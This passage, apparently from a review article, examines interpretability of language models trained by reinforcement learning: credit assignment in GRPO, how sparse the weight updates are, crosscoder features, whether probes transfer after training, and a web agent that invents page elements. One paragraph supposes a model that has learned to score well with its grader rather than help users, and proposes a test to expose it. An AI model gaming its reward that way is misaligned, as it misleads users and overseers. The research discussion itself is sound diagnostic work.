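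When a model answers a single question, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is a complete answer. The environment only appends the token, so researchers can recreate any state by giving the model the same text. They can't do this when the environment is a live website.

| Difficulty | Answering one question | Acting over many steps |
|---|---|---|
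| Small layers and narrow data | Much weaker after pretraining | Weaker, though little pretraining text records actions |
| Scarce labels | Weaker, because programs can check many answers | Returns for plans and intentions |
| Self-generated training data | Remains | Remains |
| Delayed reward | Remains | Grows with the length of the run |
| Outputs that change later inputs | Limited to the model's own text | Returns in full |
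| No matched runs to compare | Weaker, because text is easy to edit | Returns |

### What pretraining makes easier

The CoinRun layer that Hilton and colleagues studied had 32 channels. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, has 2,048 dimensions in each layer, and it learned its features from text on almost every subject. If the diversity hypothesis is right, many of those features should be interpretable. Researchers can also compare the model with a copy from just before reinforcement learning to look for what the rewards changed. The equivalent copy of a game-playing agent has only random weights.

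Labels are easier to get because a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. But a label for a whole answer may not measure what a researcher wants to know. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used reward to sort a model's reasoning into good and bad, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of features separated the two groups well, but they mostly detected whether the answer was finished rather than whether the reasoning was sound. Three simple cues (length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) separated the groups on their own with an AUC of 0.70. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random good example above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model had boxed its answer in 99 percent of the good cases and 69 percent of the bad ones.

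### One reward for a whole answer

Delayed reward remains a problem, in a different form. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO without a value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each one a reward r, and the advantage of an answer is

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If a correct answer contains a false step that the model later fixes, the tokens in the false step get 1.73 too.

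This makes the training record less informative than PPO's, which includes an advantage estimate for each action. But it is easier to interpret in one respect, because the credit no longer depends on a value function that is still being trained. Bootstrapping also no longer makes the targets drift, although they still change as the policy improves.

In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the credit more finely with a sparse autoencoder. For each token, they measured how closely its features matched those of tokens in other correct answers and in other wrong answers to the same question. They scaled the difference and added it to the answer's advantage. Average accuracy improved by up to 6.63 percent on mathematics and 5.57 percent on code. However, the scores measure association, so a token could earn credit merely because finished answers tend to contain similar tokens.

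### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged, versus 6 to 15 percent for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

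Rewards were not the main reason. The team also varied whether a model learned from text close to what it would have written itself. Some of these comparisons used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two given answers. The team counts DPO as reinforcement learning, although it doesn't require the model to generate new answers during training.

| Training | Text the model learned from | Weights unchanged |
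|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Its own correct answers | 91.2% |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Close to its own | 81.4% |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | Unlike its own | 6.8% |
| DPO, Zephyr-7B | Unlike its own | 7.7% |

Game-playing agents were harder to study because they generated their own training data, which kept shifting. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate their own data, but this seems to keep them close to a network that researchers already know. A model needs little adjustment to make text more likely if it already assigns that text a high probability.

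The percentage of weights counted as unchanged depends on how change is measured. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so the format rounds away a change of 0.00001. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.000008, so Mukherjee and colleagues, who ignored any change up to 0.00001, could miss a real change in a weight that small. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that adjusts for size and found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, still far more than after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99 percent of stored weights stay the same from one update to the next, even though the underlying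 32-bit update can change nearly every weight before rounding.

Researchers also can't tell where to look just from knowing that an update is sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the layers and that the matrix of changes in each part of the network had nearly full rank, so it can't be summarized by a few directions. But the changes do tend to fall in the same places across training runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting network with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The overlap vanished when the team rotated the network's internal coordinates without changing what it computed, which suggests that the pretrained weights largely determine where the changes occur.

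### Old features, new uses

To compare features instead of weights, researchers use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a separate output direction for each model. If d₀ is a feature's direction in the original model and d₁ its direction in the trained one, the ratio

‖d₁‖ / (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖)

is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for a feature found only in the trained model.

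In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning for one copy and supervised learning for the other. Most features were shared in every case. Supervised learning added many features with ratios above 0.8 and made others disappear, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. However, the supervised models learned from a teacher's reasoning, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own. The result may therefore have the same cause as the sparse updates, and a supervised model trained on its own correct answers might also have kept its features.

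The team also looked for features behind the improvement on subjects other than mathematics. On questions that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right, they found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were consistently more active after training. Deleting these features made the trained models fail on 14 to 46 percent of the questions. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 13 to 56 percent of the answers.

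The second result is weaker than it looks, because the original models had failed every question in the set, so changing their answers could not lower their scores. On questions with four options, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to another would be right a third of the time. Several of the gains are about that size, and the results tables include no figures for random features. The team did find effects in the same direction on two tests it hadn't used to choose the features.

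Other work also suggests that training puts existing abilities to new use. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) froze a model and trained only one vector, which it added to the activations of a single layer. At many layers, this recovered a substantial share of the improvement from full training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a direction from an original model's activations that made the reasoning version reconsider its earlier steps. The direction had no such effect in the original model, so the two models used it differently. A label from the original model could therefore describe what activates a feature but misdescribe the feature's effect after training. Developers also teach reasoning by supervised learning, so rewards needn't be responsible for the new use.

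Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning to call tools. They reserved part of their crosscoder's dictionary for features of the trained model. Strengthening one of these features raised by 65 percentage points the share of prompts on which the model called a listed tool. This was the best result from many settings, measured on 40 prompts, and the team hasn't repeated the test on new prompts.

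The crosscoders also don't reconstruct the model's activations faithfully enough to preserve its behavior. Before any steering, the trained model called a listed tool on 19 percent of prompts, but replacing its activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised the average to 50 percent. The score is lenient because it checks only whether the tool is on the list. In one example, the model asked for more details before steering. After steering, it invented a request to split a list into chunks and called a tool to do it, and the score counted this as correct. The feature clearly affects whether the model calls a tool, but it may not help the model judge when a call is appropriate.

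### Do tools built on the original model still work?

If reinforcement learning keeps most of a model's features, a probe or autoencoder fitted before training should still work afterwards. Zhao and colleagues relied on this when they froze their autoencoder before training and used it throughout. Their improved results suggest that it stayed informative.

There is little direct evidence. In a preliminary run, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took a safety probe from each of four original models and applied it to a version of that model trained only by reinforcement learning. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. But the activations had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. The paper notes that the result therefore can't show whether a probe would still work on a model that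 had changed more.

Researchers can also miss a change in behaviour if they rely on a probe that still works. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59 to 51 percent, while a probe's accuracy at reading that information showed no trend. The information apparently remained readable while the model used it less well, although the lack of a trend doesn't prove that nothing was lost.

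Gaps between what a model represents and what it answers can arise without rewards. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after further training. Probes could tell human-written from AI-written German texts, but the models couldn't when they answered, and further training made their answers worse on average. Probes also separated true from false statements containing negations almost perfectly in every model. Several models had not reflected this information in their answers, and further training corrected that. In the two models with published checkpoints from each training stage, the change in answers about authorship came during supervised fine-tuning.

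Behavioural tests, which need no interpretability tools, can reveal some of what a model learned in training, as they did for agent A in the T-shaped maze. Suppose a language model has learned either to help its users or to score well with the program that grades its answers. If the answers that help users are always the ones that score well during training, the model's answers can't show which goal it follows. Researchers could tell the model that the most helpful answer will no longer score best and see which answer it gives. Such a test could distinguish the two explanations, but it wouldn't identify the features responsible.

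### Failures that develop over a trajectory

Several of the difficulties that pretraining eased return when a model acts over many steps. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes surface-level from trajectory-level failures. A surface-level failure is a mistake in one output, such as a malformed command or a wrong fact. In a trajectory-level failure, each output may look reasonable, but the model has made a bad decision or gradually drifted from its goal. For example, an agent might keep trying a plan after the evidence suggests it won't work.

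They argue that current tools suit only the first kind, because the tools rest on three assumptions:

- A few components or input positions cause the behaviour. An agent's decision may draw on the task, the page and a long history of actions.
- Researchers can compare two nearly identical runs. An agent's runs soon diverge, and the step where a failure shows may come long after the step that caused it.
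- The explanation lies inside the model. The same computation can succeed on one website and fail on another.

Aghzal and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests are not enough, because such tests show when an agent fails but not why, and may miss rare failures. This is a reason to want internal explanations, but it is not evidence that anyone can yet produce them for long runs.

### An agent that invents search boxes

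Aghzal and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a November 2026 case study. The model worked on live websites for up to ten steps per task and had to choose each action from a list. In 300 episodes it took 2,071 actions, of which 32.6 percent weren't on the list. It often tried to use a search box that the page didn't have.

The researchers first translated each layer's activations into the words they made most likely. When the model was about to invent an element, the later layers converged on general words such as "Search" or "Find". The model seemed to be applying a strategy that is sensible for websites in general without checking whether it suited this one.

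They then looked for the components responsible by strengthening and weakening many combinations of the network's parts. The best combination corrected only 8.9 percent of invented actions and spoiled 2.4 percent of valid ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either, since the features that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly favoured unrelated words.

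A probe did much better. It predicted an invented action with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the direction of a probe fitted slightly later, where the model begins to name the element, gave these results:

| Format of the action list | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% |

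If the rates in the first row held for every action, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6 to about 9.5 percent. But 85.4 percent is the result from the best of 30 settings, and a push twice as strong corrected no invented actions and spoiled 97 percent of valid ones. The samples were probably small, since the percentages match 35 of 41 and 18 of 31 cases. Even so, the drop in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that the direction partly represents the layout of the list, not just the tendency to invent actions.

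An action also counted as corrected if it was anywhere on the list, even if it didn't help with the task. The study doesn't report whether steered agents completed more tasks. Measuring that would require a closed-loop test.

The position paper uses this failure as its example of a trajectory-level failure, but it fits that category poorly, because an invented element is visible in a single output and an intervention at a single step usually prevents it. The study therefore shows that current tools struggle even with a fairly local agent failure, but it doesn't test goal drift or stubborn persistence. It also covers only one model and doesn't compare versions before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training by reward makes such failures harder to explain.
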